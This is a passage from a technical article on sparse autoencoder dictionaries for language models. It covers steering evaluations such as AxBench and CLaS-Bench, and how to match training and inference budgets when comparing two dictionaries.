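$$x' = b + Dz' + e = x + D(z' - z)$$

A null edit now leaves the activation as it was.

The error can easily be larger than the edit. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance leaves 15% unexplained, so the length of its error is typically about √0.15, or 39%, of the activation's distance from the average. If that distance is 100 and the edit is 20 long, losing the error moves the activation about twice as far as the edit does. A team that compared A and B this way would favour the dictionary with the better reconstruction, regardless of how good its politeness latent was.

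Restoring the error does not ensure that the model would naturally produce the edited activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has three internal numbers and outputs the sum of the last two. One input gives (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and another gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Copying the first input's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into the second gives (1, 1, 0), which also has an output of 1. The edit reproduces the first input's output by changing the second number, although the two outputs normally differ because of the third. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a direction can control the model, but not that the model ordinarily uses it.

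### Edits under batch selection

Batch selection can make the same edit to an input have different effects in different batches. In the earlier worked example, one input's second latent had a pre-activation of 3, and whether it was active depended on the other input in the batch. Zeroing this latent would subtract three times its direction in one batch and do nothing in another. Clamping it at 10 would add seven times the direction in the first batch and ten times in the second. Adding a fixed multiple of the direction avoids this problem only if the researcher keeps the original activation. If the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation, the result still depends on which latents near the cutoff are selected in that batch.

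The differences grow as the model writes, because one changed word alters the text that follows. They can also make a search for the best steering strength unreliable. If the software generates answers at 14 strengths in a single batch, the text produced at each strength affects the cutoff, and so the edits, at the other 13. Rerunning only the winning strength could then produce a different answer.

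### AxBench

*AxBench* tests 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts come from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, the model answers 10 ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards the concept. It tries 14 steering strengths, chooses the one that does best on five of the instructions, and scores that strength on the other five.

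A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The overall score is zero if any rating is zero.

For the SAE, the developers added the direction of the latent whose label matched the concept. For difference-in-means, they took the average activation on texts containing the concept, subtracted the average on texts without it, and added the resulting direction. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept. They also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in a text.

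| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen by detection score | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A dictionary's lead on probing tasks is therefore poor evidence that it will steer better.

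Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half, while difference-in-means beat it on only 58.7%. Difference-in-means also had 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas the standard SAE method relied on an automatically written label, so a latent with a wrong label would fail the test even if its direction worked well. Such labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas, and the developers acknowledge that this partly explains the SAEs' low scores.

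### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that many of the benchmark's latents were unsuitable for steering. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly change what the model writes. For example, one latent responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a latent for hair produced coherent sentences about a girl's hair.

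To find latents of the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours when multiplied by the model's output matrix. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. If its probability is *p* and its rank is *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, the latent's output score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

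caused by the edit. This takes about one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples. The next table gives steering scores on the concepts for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method and source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
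| Difference-in-means, *AxBench* | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA, *AxBench* | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Within the rerun, filtering raised the SAE score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. But at layer 31, about three-quarters of the total gain over the original result appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. The rerun moved the SAE score at that layer by 0.247, while the original gap between difference-in-means and the SAE was only 0.018. Scores from separate runs of this benchmark therefore can't be used to compare methods whose scores are that close.

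The filter also changes the set of concepts being scored. If the first latent for "hair" fails, the filter drops the concept from the average rather than substituting a better latent. The other methods' scores still cover all 500 concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier to steer towards by any method, difference-in-means would also score higher on them. A fair test would score every method on the remaining concepts and report how many the filter removed.

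Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with user tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched latents to tags by how well each latent's activity predicted the tag, removed latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They clamped each latent on every token and added the reconstruction error back. On several sites, the average steering score was close to the original LoRA result.

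Again the concepts differed, because the procedure kept only tags for which the dictionary had a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on these simpler concepts than on the original ones, and it still outscored the SAE when both used the same concepts and instructions. The judge also made mistakes, sometimes giving a concept score of 0 to a text that fully matched the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results fell only modestly when they removed the output-score filter, so better labels may achieve much of what filtering does. They also found that SAEs with an L0 of about 10 steered roughly as well as denser ones, so a low L0 does not seem essential for steering. Both replies show that a dictionary's steering score can rise substantially without any change to the dictionary.

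### Steering a model into another language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and each target language is tested with questions in all 32. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the answers' relevance to the question, as rated by a language model.

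On Llama 3.1 8B, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the raw activations, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two prompting methods scored about 67, below difference-in-means on raw activations, although prompting easily outperformed difference-in-means on AxBench. One reason is that adding "Respond in English" to questions in other languages usually failed, with a score of 7.1 for English. For Georgian and Maltese, prompting did far better than either steering method.

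The SAE version averages the codes for the target and source languages, subtracts one average from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to the code. The benchmark's developers suggest that reconstruction error may explain its low score. Their edit restores each token's error, so simple replacement damage cannot be the cause, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. But the steering direction itself can still be incomplete. Averaging *x* = *b* + *Dz* + *e* over each language and subtracting gives

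$$\Delta x = D\,\Delta z + \Delta e$$

The left side is the raw difference-in-means direction. The SAE version uses only *D*Δ*z*, so it omits any part of the difference between languages that falls in the SAE's reconstruction error. This loss could be large for languages that were rare in the SAE's training data. The SAE version scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, where the raw method scored 84.6.

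The 42.2-point gap does not measure the effect of this loss alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the selected raw method used layer 20, while the SAE version used layer 25. The raw method also had more layers to choose from, since SAEs were available at only five. The strength is also uncertain, because the listed settings give 5 for both methods but the benchmark's discussion places the SAE's best result at 15. The result favours the raw method as a complete procedure, but it does not show that the dictionary was the reason.

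### Fifteen dictionaries at the same strength

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) controlled the comparison more tightly. The model, AION-1, estimates galaxy properties from images and a map of where a survey's software detected objects. Moving the map by 25 pixels typically changed the estimated brightness by 79%, although the image stayed the same. Kendiukhov tried to undo this change by adding a direction to the model's activations. A recovery of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means the estimate returned to its value with the correct map.

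The 15 BatchTopK dictionaries had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 latents and a *k* of 16, 32 or 64. Kendiukhov trained them all on the same activations and tested them on the same 192 galaxies. For each dictionary, the steering direction came from the latents that responded most differently to correct and displaced maps. Kendiukhov rescaled every direction, including those from the simpler methods, to the same length.

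The 15 dictionaries recovered between 26.0% and 74.7%, with a median of 52.2%. All of them beat a random direction (13.4%), but 13 did worse than difference-in-means (64.3%). Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, recovered between 68.1% and 73.4%, and only one dictionary beat it at matched sparsity.

The next table shows recoveries at *k* = 32 for three training runs of each width.

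| Width | First run | Second run | Third run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 62.8% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 57.4% |
| 8,192 | 31.5% | 26.0% | 34.2% | 30.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.2% | 69.7% | 52.2% | 58.7% |

Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 points. The narrowest and widest dictionaries are indistinguishable on these figures, and comparing one run of each could have favoured either. The middle width did worse in every run, so three seeds were enough to detect a large difference. The highest recovery, 74.7%, came from a single run at *k* = 16 and could be partly luck.

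Reconstruction error did not predict steering performance. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error recovered 53.5%. The best dictionary for steering had nearly three times as much error, and only 10.5% of its latents were alive.

This is strong evidence that one training run per design is too few, but it covers only one scientific model, one layer and one kind of edit. Kendiukhov chose latents by their activity, and the AxBench replies suggest that choosing them by their effect might have raised the dictionaries' scores. Training was not exactly reproducible even with a fixed seed, so some of the variation between runs may have causes other than the seed.

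### What to match between two dictionaries

The team comparing A and B on politeness should first measure the size of each edit. A strength of 5 moves the activation by different amounts in two dictionaries if their directions differ in length. Even when all directions have length 1, the size of an edit to several latents depends on the angles between their directions. If two latents each rise by 1, the activation moves by 1.41 when their directions are at right angles, by 1.73 when their cosine similarity is 0.5, and by 1.00 when it is −0.5. The team can compare edits by the length of the change in the activation, *D*(*z*′ − *z*), averaged over tokens if the edit is a clamp.

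Larger edits are not always more informative. In the astronomy study, even the random direction recovered 48% at higher strengths. The team should therefore include random directions of the same length and test a range of lengths, since A and B may work best at different ones.

The number of edited latents also matters. If A has one politeness latent and B splits politeness across three, editing one latent in each would put B at a disadvantage. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting only the latents with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so adding related latents may help. The team could test each dictionary with one, three and ten edited latents, keeping the total length of the edit equal.

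Both dictionaries should come from the same layer, because the layer affects steering results. On CLaS-Bench, difference-in-means steering worked at low strength in early layers but needed more strength in later ones, and strong edits to early layers made the text incoherent. Arad and colleagues found that latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers. If the two designs work best at different layers, the team can search the same set of layers for each.

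The search for a strength should use the same number of settings and the same separate set of instructions. AxBench used five answers to choose each strength, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 in each round of a repeated search. Their approach makes an unlucky choice less likely. The spacing of the settings can also matter. AxBench multiplied each setting by the latent's highest recorded value, so one extreme value could make every step too large for that latent.

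When the team selects latents, both dictionaries should get the same labelled examples and the same number of trial edits. If the team tests 50 candidate latents from A on real outputs but takes the first latent in B with a plausible label, the result mostly measures the difference in selection effort. If neither search finds a usable latent for a concept, that concept should still count as a failure for both.

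Side effects can reverse a ranking. If A makes 80% of replies polite but lowers accuracy on billing questions by six points, while B makes 75% polite and lowers accuracy by one point, B would probably be more useful. On AxBench, stronger steering made replies less relevant to the instruction for every steering method. AxBench's ratings would not show that a fluent reply gave the wrong refund amount, so the team needs separate tests of what should stay the same, like those RAVEL has for facts. Such side effects may occur because a direction mixes several concepts, which can result from training at too low an L0.

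### Crossing dictionaries with selection rules and controllers

Matching settings one at a time does not show how much each part of a steering system contributes. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that combines every dictionary with every selection rule and every controller. The selection rules could be supervised or unsupervised. A static controller applies the same edit to all inputs, while a gated one applies it only to inputs that are classified as needing it. Several recent safety systems combine chosen latents with a gate, so their improvement over static steering need not come from better latents.

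The following scores are invented to show how the results could be read for A and B. Higher is better.

| Selection rule | Controller | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By activity | Static | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| By activity | Gated | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| By effect on output | Static | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| By effect on output | Gated | 0.64 | 0.63 |

With the same selection rule and controller, A leads B by 0.14 or 0.15 when latents are selected by activity and by 0.01 when they are selected by effect. The two dictionaries therefore contain about equally good latents for this task, but A's are easier to find, which helps anyone who can test only a few edits. The gate adds 0.08 or 0.09 in every case, so its benefit does not depend on the dictionary. A team that published only A's best system and B's simplest would report a lead of 0.29, because the two systems would also differ in selection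 rule and controller.

Lamsiyah and colleagues would keep the data splits, labels and tuning budgets equal, and include directions taken directly from the raw activations. They would plot success on the target behaviour against the abilities the model retains, instead of reporting a single score. This matters most for gates, whose main purpose is to avoid unnecessary edits.

The proposal does not specify repeated training runs, but the astronomy results suggest they are needed. With three runs each of A and B, the four combinations in the table would require 24 evaluations but only six trained dictionaries, because changing the selection rule or controller does not require retraining.

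## Matching training budgets

In the customer email example, dictionary A might lead by one point because it was trained on 500 million tokens and B on 100 million. A team can match the data, the computation or the number of attempts, but matching one usually makes another unequal.

### What a team can hold equal

- Tokens measure the data, but a count may or may not include repeats. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 200,000 distinct tokens for 5,000 steps of 256 activations, so each activation came up about six times.
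- Steps are updates to the SAE's weights. Karvonen and colleagues used 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, which makes about 244,000 steps. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072, which would give only about 3,800 steps on the same data.
- FLOPs measure the arithmetic, which grows with the width of the dictionary as well as the number of tokens.
- Parameters are the numbers that the SAE learns. They determine how much memory it needs.
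- Wall-clock time also depends on hardware and software. At the largest scales, Gao and colleagues found that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than their optimised one.
- Tuning runs are the trial dictionaries that a team trains to find good settings and then discards.

### Equal tokens at two widths

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate training compute at six FLOPs per parameter per token. A standard SAE has about 2*md* parameters, where *m* is its width and *d* is the length of an activation, so

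$$\text{FLOPs per token} \approx 6 \times 2md = 12\,md$$

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries. A dictionary of 4,096 latents therefore takes about 113 million FLOPs per token, and one of 65,536 takes about 1.8 billion. If both train on 500 million tokens, the wide dictionary uses 16 times as much compute. (The formula assumes that the software does the arithmetic for every latent. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips most of the work for inactive latents, which can cut the total by up to a factor of six.)

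These are roughly the smallest and largest widths in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues state that they held the number of training steps fixed, so FLOPs grew in proportion to dictionary size. Their wider dictionaries generally had better loss recovered and interpretability scores, but they also took more compute to train.

In another respect, training on the same number of tokens puts wide dictionaries at a disadvantage, because each latent is active less often on average. With an L0 of 80 and 500 million tokens, an average latent is active about 9.8 million times in the narrow dictionary and about 610,000 times in the wide one. Most designs got worse at absorption and SCR as they got wider. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that wide dictionaries split concepts into narrower ones, but too little training per latent could also have contributed.

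The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, may also need to change with dictionary width. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate at which training converged fell in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the width. By that rule, a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about a quarter of the rate. SAEBench used one rate for every width, which may have suited some widths better than others.

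### The cost of running the host model

The SAE's own FLOPs don't include the compute needed to produce its training data, which requires running text through the host model (the language model under study). Gemma 2 2B has about 2 billion parameters outside its word embeddings, and a forward pass takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter. Running it as far as its middle layer therefore uses about 2 billion FLOPs per token, slightly more than training the wide dictionary.

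If each dictionary needs its own pass through the host model, training takes a total of about 2.1 billion FLOPs per token for the narrow dictionary and 3.8 billion for the wide one. The wide dictionary then takes 1.8 times as much compute, rather than 16 times.

A team can avoid running the language model twice over the same text by training both dictionaries on the same stream of activations, or by saving the activations to disk. Mendoza-Smith extracted 210,000 activations from a small model in about 40 seconds and reused them for later runs. Saving 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B would take about 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. Karvonen and colleagues kept only a rolling buffer of 250,000 activations, which takes little storage but means a later run would have to process the text again.

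With a much larger host model, extraction would account for most of the total compute. Halving the SAE's FLOPs would then save little, while halving the number of tokens would save almost half the total.

### Training to a compute limit or to convergence

Gao and colleagues are the main source for SAE scaling laws, formulas that relate reconstruction error to compute, width and sparsity. They distinguished two ways to decide when to stop training.

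One way to match training budgets is to find the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, whether or not training has finished. Gao and colleagues borrowed this method from language model training and found that error followed a power law in compute, except for the smallest SAEs. They called the method arguably unprincipled for SAEs, because an SAE's reconstructions matter less than its latents, whereas a language model is trained for its predictions.

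The other way is to train until the error stops falling, which shows the best reconstruction a method can reach at a given width *m*. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as *m*^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and *m*^0.65 for GPT-4. A dictionary 16 times as wide would need five or six times as many tokens, and so 84 to 97 times as much SAE compute. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, to convergence. In practice, they would choose a budget between the two.

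The next table applies these rules to the two Gemma dictionaries, assuming that the wide one is trained on 500 million tokens and that the exponents above also hold for Gemma.

| What the team holds equal | Tokens for the narrow dictionary |
|---|---|
| Closeness to convergence | 80 to 95 million |
| Tokens | 500 million |
| Total FLOPs, with a separate host pass for each | About 900 million |
| SAE FLOPs only | 8 billion |

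The narrow dictionary's fair share of data thus varies about a hundredfold with the rule.

Training to convergence does not remove the effect of width. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,m^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

where *L* is their normalised reconstruction error at convergence. At *k* = 32, it gives about 0.59 for 4,096 latents and 0.45 for 65,536. The second term, about 0.20 in both cases, does not depend on width. If a new design is also wider than its rival, it should reconstruct better at convergence even if the design itself contributes nothing.

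### When task scores level off

Reconstruction may keep improving after a dictionary is good enough for a downstream task. Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points during training. Many measures reached most of their final value by 50 million of the 500 million tokens and then improved slowly. The team cautioned that a small gain in a score can accompany a large change in quality, and that wider dictionaries may benefit from more training.

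Stopping at 50 million tokens might work slightly better than those results suggest. SAEBench lowers the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of training, and a 50-million-token snapshot from a longer run misses that phase, which a run planned to end at 50 million tokens would include.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tested smaller budgets by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. It covered four designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka with BatchTopK selection) on three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B). The SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 latents, except on Qwen, where all had 65,536. The table gives scores for one configuration, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and *k* = 80.

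| Training tokens | Loss recovered | One-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 0.555 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.540 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 0.578 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | 0.573 |

Loss recovered rises early and then barely changes. Probing accuracy varies by up to 5.8 points with no consistent trend. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of that variation may be due to chance.

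Averages across configurations are steadier. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the 500-million-token versions scored 1.8 points higher on one-latent probing than those trained on 5 million tokens and 1.6 points higher than those trained on 25 million. They scored only 0.4 points higher than the 50-million-token versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. For BatchTopK, none of the probing differences was clearly significant, but with only four configurations the test could easily have missed a real one. On absorption, however, ReLU SAEs did significantly worse after 500 million tokens than after any of the smaller budgets.

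It is unclear how much computation the smaller budgets saved. The paper states that the number of optimisation steps was the same throughout and that each selected activation was used once. These statements cannot both be true with its batch size of 2,048, because 5 million activations would last only about 2,400 steps.

The sparsity results suggest that all runs took the same number of steps and that those with fewer tokens reused activations. The ReLU penalty took 5,000 steps to reach full strength, so a 5-million-token run that stopped after 2,400 steps would have ended at about half strength and probably had a much higher L0 than a longer run. Yet at the strongest penalty and the smaller width, L0 was 83.4 with 5 million tokens and 84.0 with 500 million. If the number of steps was the same, the study shows that SAEs can be trained on less varied data, but not that they need less training.

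The experiment did not reduce the host model's work either, because the software ran the full stream of text through the model and then discarded up to 99% of the activations. Processing only 5 million tokens of text would save that work, but it would mean training on many neighbouring tokens from fewer documents, and the results might differ.

### Choosing which activations to keep

The study also compared random selection with a method that picks activations far apart to get a more varied sample. Random selection gave better reconstruction, but the other method scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons.

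That advantage may come partly from a difference in realised sparsity. With 5 million training tokens and *k* = 80, the smaller BatchTopK SAE on Gemma had an L0 of 79.8 when trained on the random sample but 50.9 when trained on the varied one. Activations in the varied sample had 29% larger norms on average, which probably set the threshold too high for ordinary text. Interpretability scores tend to be better at low L0, so the comparison between the two samples was not fair, even with the same number of tokens and the same *k*.

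### Latents that keep changing

The study then tested whether the small-budget SAEs had learned the same latents as the 500-million-token reference. It paired each SAE's latents one to one with the reference's, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

| Training tokens | Gemma, ReLU | Gemma, BatchTopK | Qwen, BatchTopK | Pythia, BatchTopK |
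|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% |

Even when the BatchTopK SAEs scored about as well as the reference, most of their latents had no close match in it. Under a looser test, requiring only that both pairings agree, 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents already had a match at 5 million tokens. But latents matched this way can be very different. In one pair with moderate similarity, the small-budget latent responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematics and code.

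Scores can level off while latents keep changing because different latents can work equally well for the same task. Suppose one dictionary divides complaints into late deliveries and damaged goods, while another divides them into angry and polite ones. A two-latent probe could detect complaints equally well with either pair, even though no latent in one pair closely matches a latent in the other. Similarly, in the study's theoretical analysis, more data makes two dictionaries converge only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents. If several dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, extra data cannot determine which one the SAE learns.

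To interpret these percentages, we would need to compare two 500-million-token SAEs with different random starts as a control, which the study did not do. If those SAEs shared only 35% of their latents, 29% would be close to the practical maximum. Other researchers have found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different latents.

The runs may also have started from the same random initialisation. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents had the same index out of 16,384 or more, which would be very unlikely if the initialisations were different. If they were the same, a latent that barely changed during training could count as shared even if neither SAE had learned anything. The table is good evidence that latents keep changing after scores level off, but it does not establish how many training tokens are needed to make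 them reproducible.

Scores for much wider dictionaries may not level off at 50 million tokens. In Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents, the features their probes tested for began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens.

### Matching width or FLOPs

Whether Switch SAEs outperform TopK SAEs depends on how their training budgets are matched. Mudide and colleagues divided a dictionary into several smaller SAEs, called experts, and trained a router to send each activation to one of them. With *N* experts, only 1/*N* of the dictionary is computed for any input, so training takes about 12*md*/*N* FLOPs per token. They compared Switch SAEs with TopK SAEs of 24,576 latents, using about 820 million tokens of GPT-2 Small activations.

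| Held equal | Latents in the Switch SAE | FLOPs compared with TopK | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 49,152 to 196,608 | About the same | Switch |
| Width | 24,576 | 1/16 to 1/128 | TopK |

A Switch SAE reconstructs better than a TopK SAE trained with the same compute, but worse than one with the same number of latents. It often matched the TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the compute. In the equal-FLOPs comparison, the Switch SAE has up to eight times as many latents, which makes reconstruction easier but takes more memory for weights.

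A Switch SAE can explain almost as much variance as a TopK SAE of equal width. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in each SAE, a Switch SAE with eight experts explained 95.5% of the variance, compared with 96.1% for TopK, using about an eighth of the FLOPs. On the outputs of other parts of GPT-2, the gap was often several percentage points.

Duplication is part of the problem, because each input goes to only one expert and several experts may need their own copy of a common feature. Between 5% and 10% of directions in the equal-width Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with none in TopK SAEs. The dictionary therefore contains fewer distinct directions than its stated width. Mudide and colleagues noted that duplicates might make steering harder, but they did not run downstream tests. They also expected large savings in wall-clock time from placing each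 expert on its own processor, but did not measure them.

A later design in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) activates several experts for each input and rescales features. Using at least two experts greatly reduced the share of near-duplicate features, and at an L0 of 16 the rescaling cut it by more than half. But if the experts stay the same size, two active experts use about twice as much compute as one, so a comparison at equal FLOPs has to account for the number of active experts.

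### Matching parameters

Matching two SAEs on parameter count can change the task itself, so the comparison may be unfair even though both have the same number of values to learn. Mendoza-Smith's results show this with Expander SAEs, in which each dictionary direction has only a few non-zero entries, in positions chosen at random before training. On Qwen2.5-3B, where an activation has 2,048 entries, an Expander SAE with seven non-zero entries per direction learned 293 times fewer decoder values than an ordinary SAE of the same width. Its loss recovered was 0.828, compared with 0.983 for the ordinary SAE.

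To give an ordinary SAE the same number of decoder values as an Expander SAE, the researcher has to remove latents. On Pythia-70M, an activation has 512 entries, and the Expander SAE had 4,096 latents, with 64 active at a time. The ordinary SAE would shrink as follows.

| Non-zero entries per Expander direction | Latents left in the ordinary SAE |
|---|---|
| 7 | 56 |
| 50 | 400 |
| 200 | 1,600 |

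With 56 latents, the SAE cannot have 64 active. With 400, it has fewer directions than the activation has entries, so it cannot represent every activation even with all its latents active. It also lacks the surplus of directions that researchers use to separate overlapping features. Mendoza-Smith excluded the smallest case. In the other cases, the Expander SAE's loss recovered was 0.10 to 0.21 higher.

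On larger models the result reversed, and the smaller ordinary SAE led by 0.012 to 0.026 on Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.060 to 0.115 on Llama 3.2 1B. Part of that gap came from how the encoders computed the codes, which is a question of inference budget. But one of these ordinary SAEs had only 240 latents, compared with the Expander SAE's 16,384, and 64 of the 240 were active on every input, so someone looking for thousands of specific concepts would learn little from the ordinary SAE's better score.

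SAEs with the same number of parameters can also differ in how much training they received. Mendoza-Smith trained an ordinary SAE, kept the 200 largest entries of each direction, and trained it again. The resulting SAE had a loss recovered of 0.934, compared with 0.902 for an Expander SAE with the same number of decoder values, but it needed two training runs. Training the Expander SAE for twice as long would have made the comparison fairer.

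### The hidden cost of tuning

The number of training tokens a paper reports usually covers one finished dictionary. If the SAE was trained with a sparsity penalty, the team may have had to train many others to reach the intended L0. Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five penalty strengths for their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 Small, and a full grid would take 20 runs. Even then, they had to interpolate between runs to compare designs at an L0 of exactly 128. With TopK, they did not need to search over penalties, but they still had to search for a learning rate.

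The data study shows how a sweep can miss its target. It used the same six penalties at both widths for ReLU SAEs on Gemma. These are the L0 values after 500 million tokens.

| Penalty | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1,290 | 1,924 |
| 0.015 | 914 | 1,332 |
| 0.020 | 564 | 804 |
| 0.030 | 271 | 378 |
| 0.040 | 163 | 220 |
| 0.060 | 84 | 107 |

The BatchTopK SAEs in the same study had L0 values near 80 and 160. At the smaller width, two of the six ReLU SAEs had L0 values close enough for a direct comparison. At the larger width none did, so the team would need to do more runs or interpolate.

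Each run in a sweep adds a point to the curve of score against L0, so the extra runs have some use. Some penalty-based designs can avoid a sweep over penalties. The study's JumpReLU SAEs, for example, were trained towards a stated L0, and on Gemma they came within 5% of it after 500 million tokens.

Extra runs also make a high best score more likely by chance. Retraining one SAE design from different random starts has produced a standard deviation of about 0.004 in one-latent probing accuracy. If a team trained 20 equally good dictionaries with that spread and reported the best, the reported score would be about 0.0075 above average, or three-quarters of dictionary A's lead. To avoid this, the team should choose settings on separate validation data, give each design the same number of runs or the same total tuning compute, and retrain the chosen design from new random starts.

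### Which rule answers which question

| Practical question | What to hold equal |
|---|---|
| Which existing dictionary should we use? | Nothing in training, because that cost is already paid |
| Is a new selection rule or loss better in itself? | Width, L0, data, steps and tuning effort |
| Which method gives the best dictionary for our compute budget? | Total FLOPs, including tuning and any new host passes; width and tokens may differ |
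| Which method makes the best use of scarce data? | Distinct tokens, with as many repeats as each method needs |
| How good can each method become? | Closeness to convergence, at the same width |
| Which dictionary fits on our device? | Stored size, including the positions of any non-zero entries |
| Which method can finish by Friday? | Wall-clock time on the same hardware |

If the email team only needs a working classifier, it can use dictionary A without correcting for A's longer training. To claim that A's design is better, it should retrain B on the same 500 million tokens, at the same width and L0, and with as much tuning as A received. If B's width differs, the team should also tune the learning rate for each dictionary. The average results suggest that B would gain little from training beyond 100 million tokens. But scores from single runs in the data study changed by several points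 between budgets, so A could lose its one-point lead even if the average gain is small.

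## Matching inference budgets

In the customer email example, dictionary A's one-point lead may come from its ten encoding passes, compared with one for dictionary B. The team trains a dictionary only once, but it would have to run the extra passes on every email.

### Why one pass can miss the best code

Suppose two dictionary directions of length 1, *d*₁ and *d*₂, have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an activation contains only the first feature, at size 2. The best code, (2, 0), reconstructs the activation exactly. If the encoder uses the dictionary directions as its weights, the first latent's pre-activation is 2 and the second's is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, although the second feature is absent. With a threshold of 1, both latents are active and the squared error is 1.2² = 1.44. A threshold above 1.2 would keep the second latent inactive on this input, but the encoder would then miss the second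 feature when it appeared alone at size 1.2.

A trained encoder can do better by using weights that differ from the dictionary directions. For the second latent it could use (*d*₂ − 0.6*d*₁)/0.64, which is at right angles to *d*₁ and gives zero for this input. These weights have length 1.25, however, so they pick up 25% more noise than *d*₂ would, even on inputs that don't contain the first feature. The encoder also cannot cancel every overlap among 4,096 latents, because in 512 dimensions a set of weights can be at right angles to at most 511 independent directions.

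A search can make a correction that depends on the input. If nothing is left after subtracting the first feature's contribution, it can keep the second latent at zero. Statisticians call this explaining away. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves a related limit for features that are either present or absent, with random noise added. If a feature's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no encoder with one fixed set of weights for that latent can give the correct probability of the feature on every input. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and fixed-threshold BatchTopK, but not TopK, whose latents compete with one another.

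### The amortisation gap

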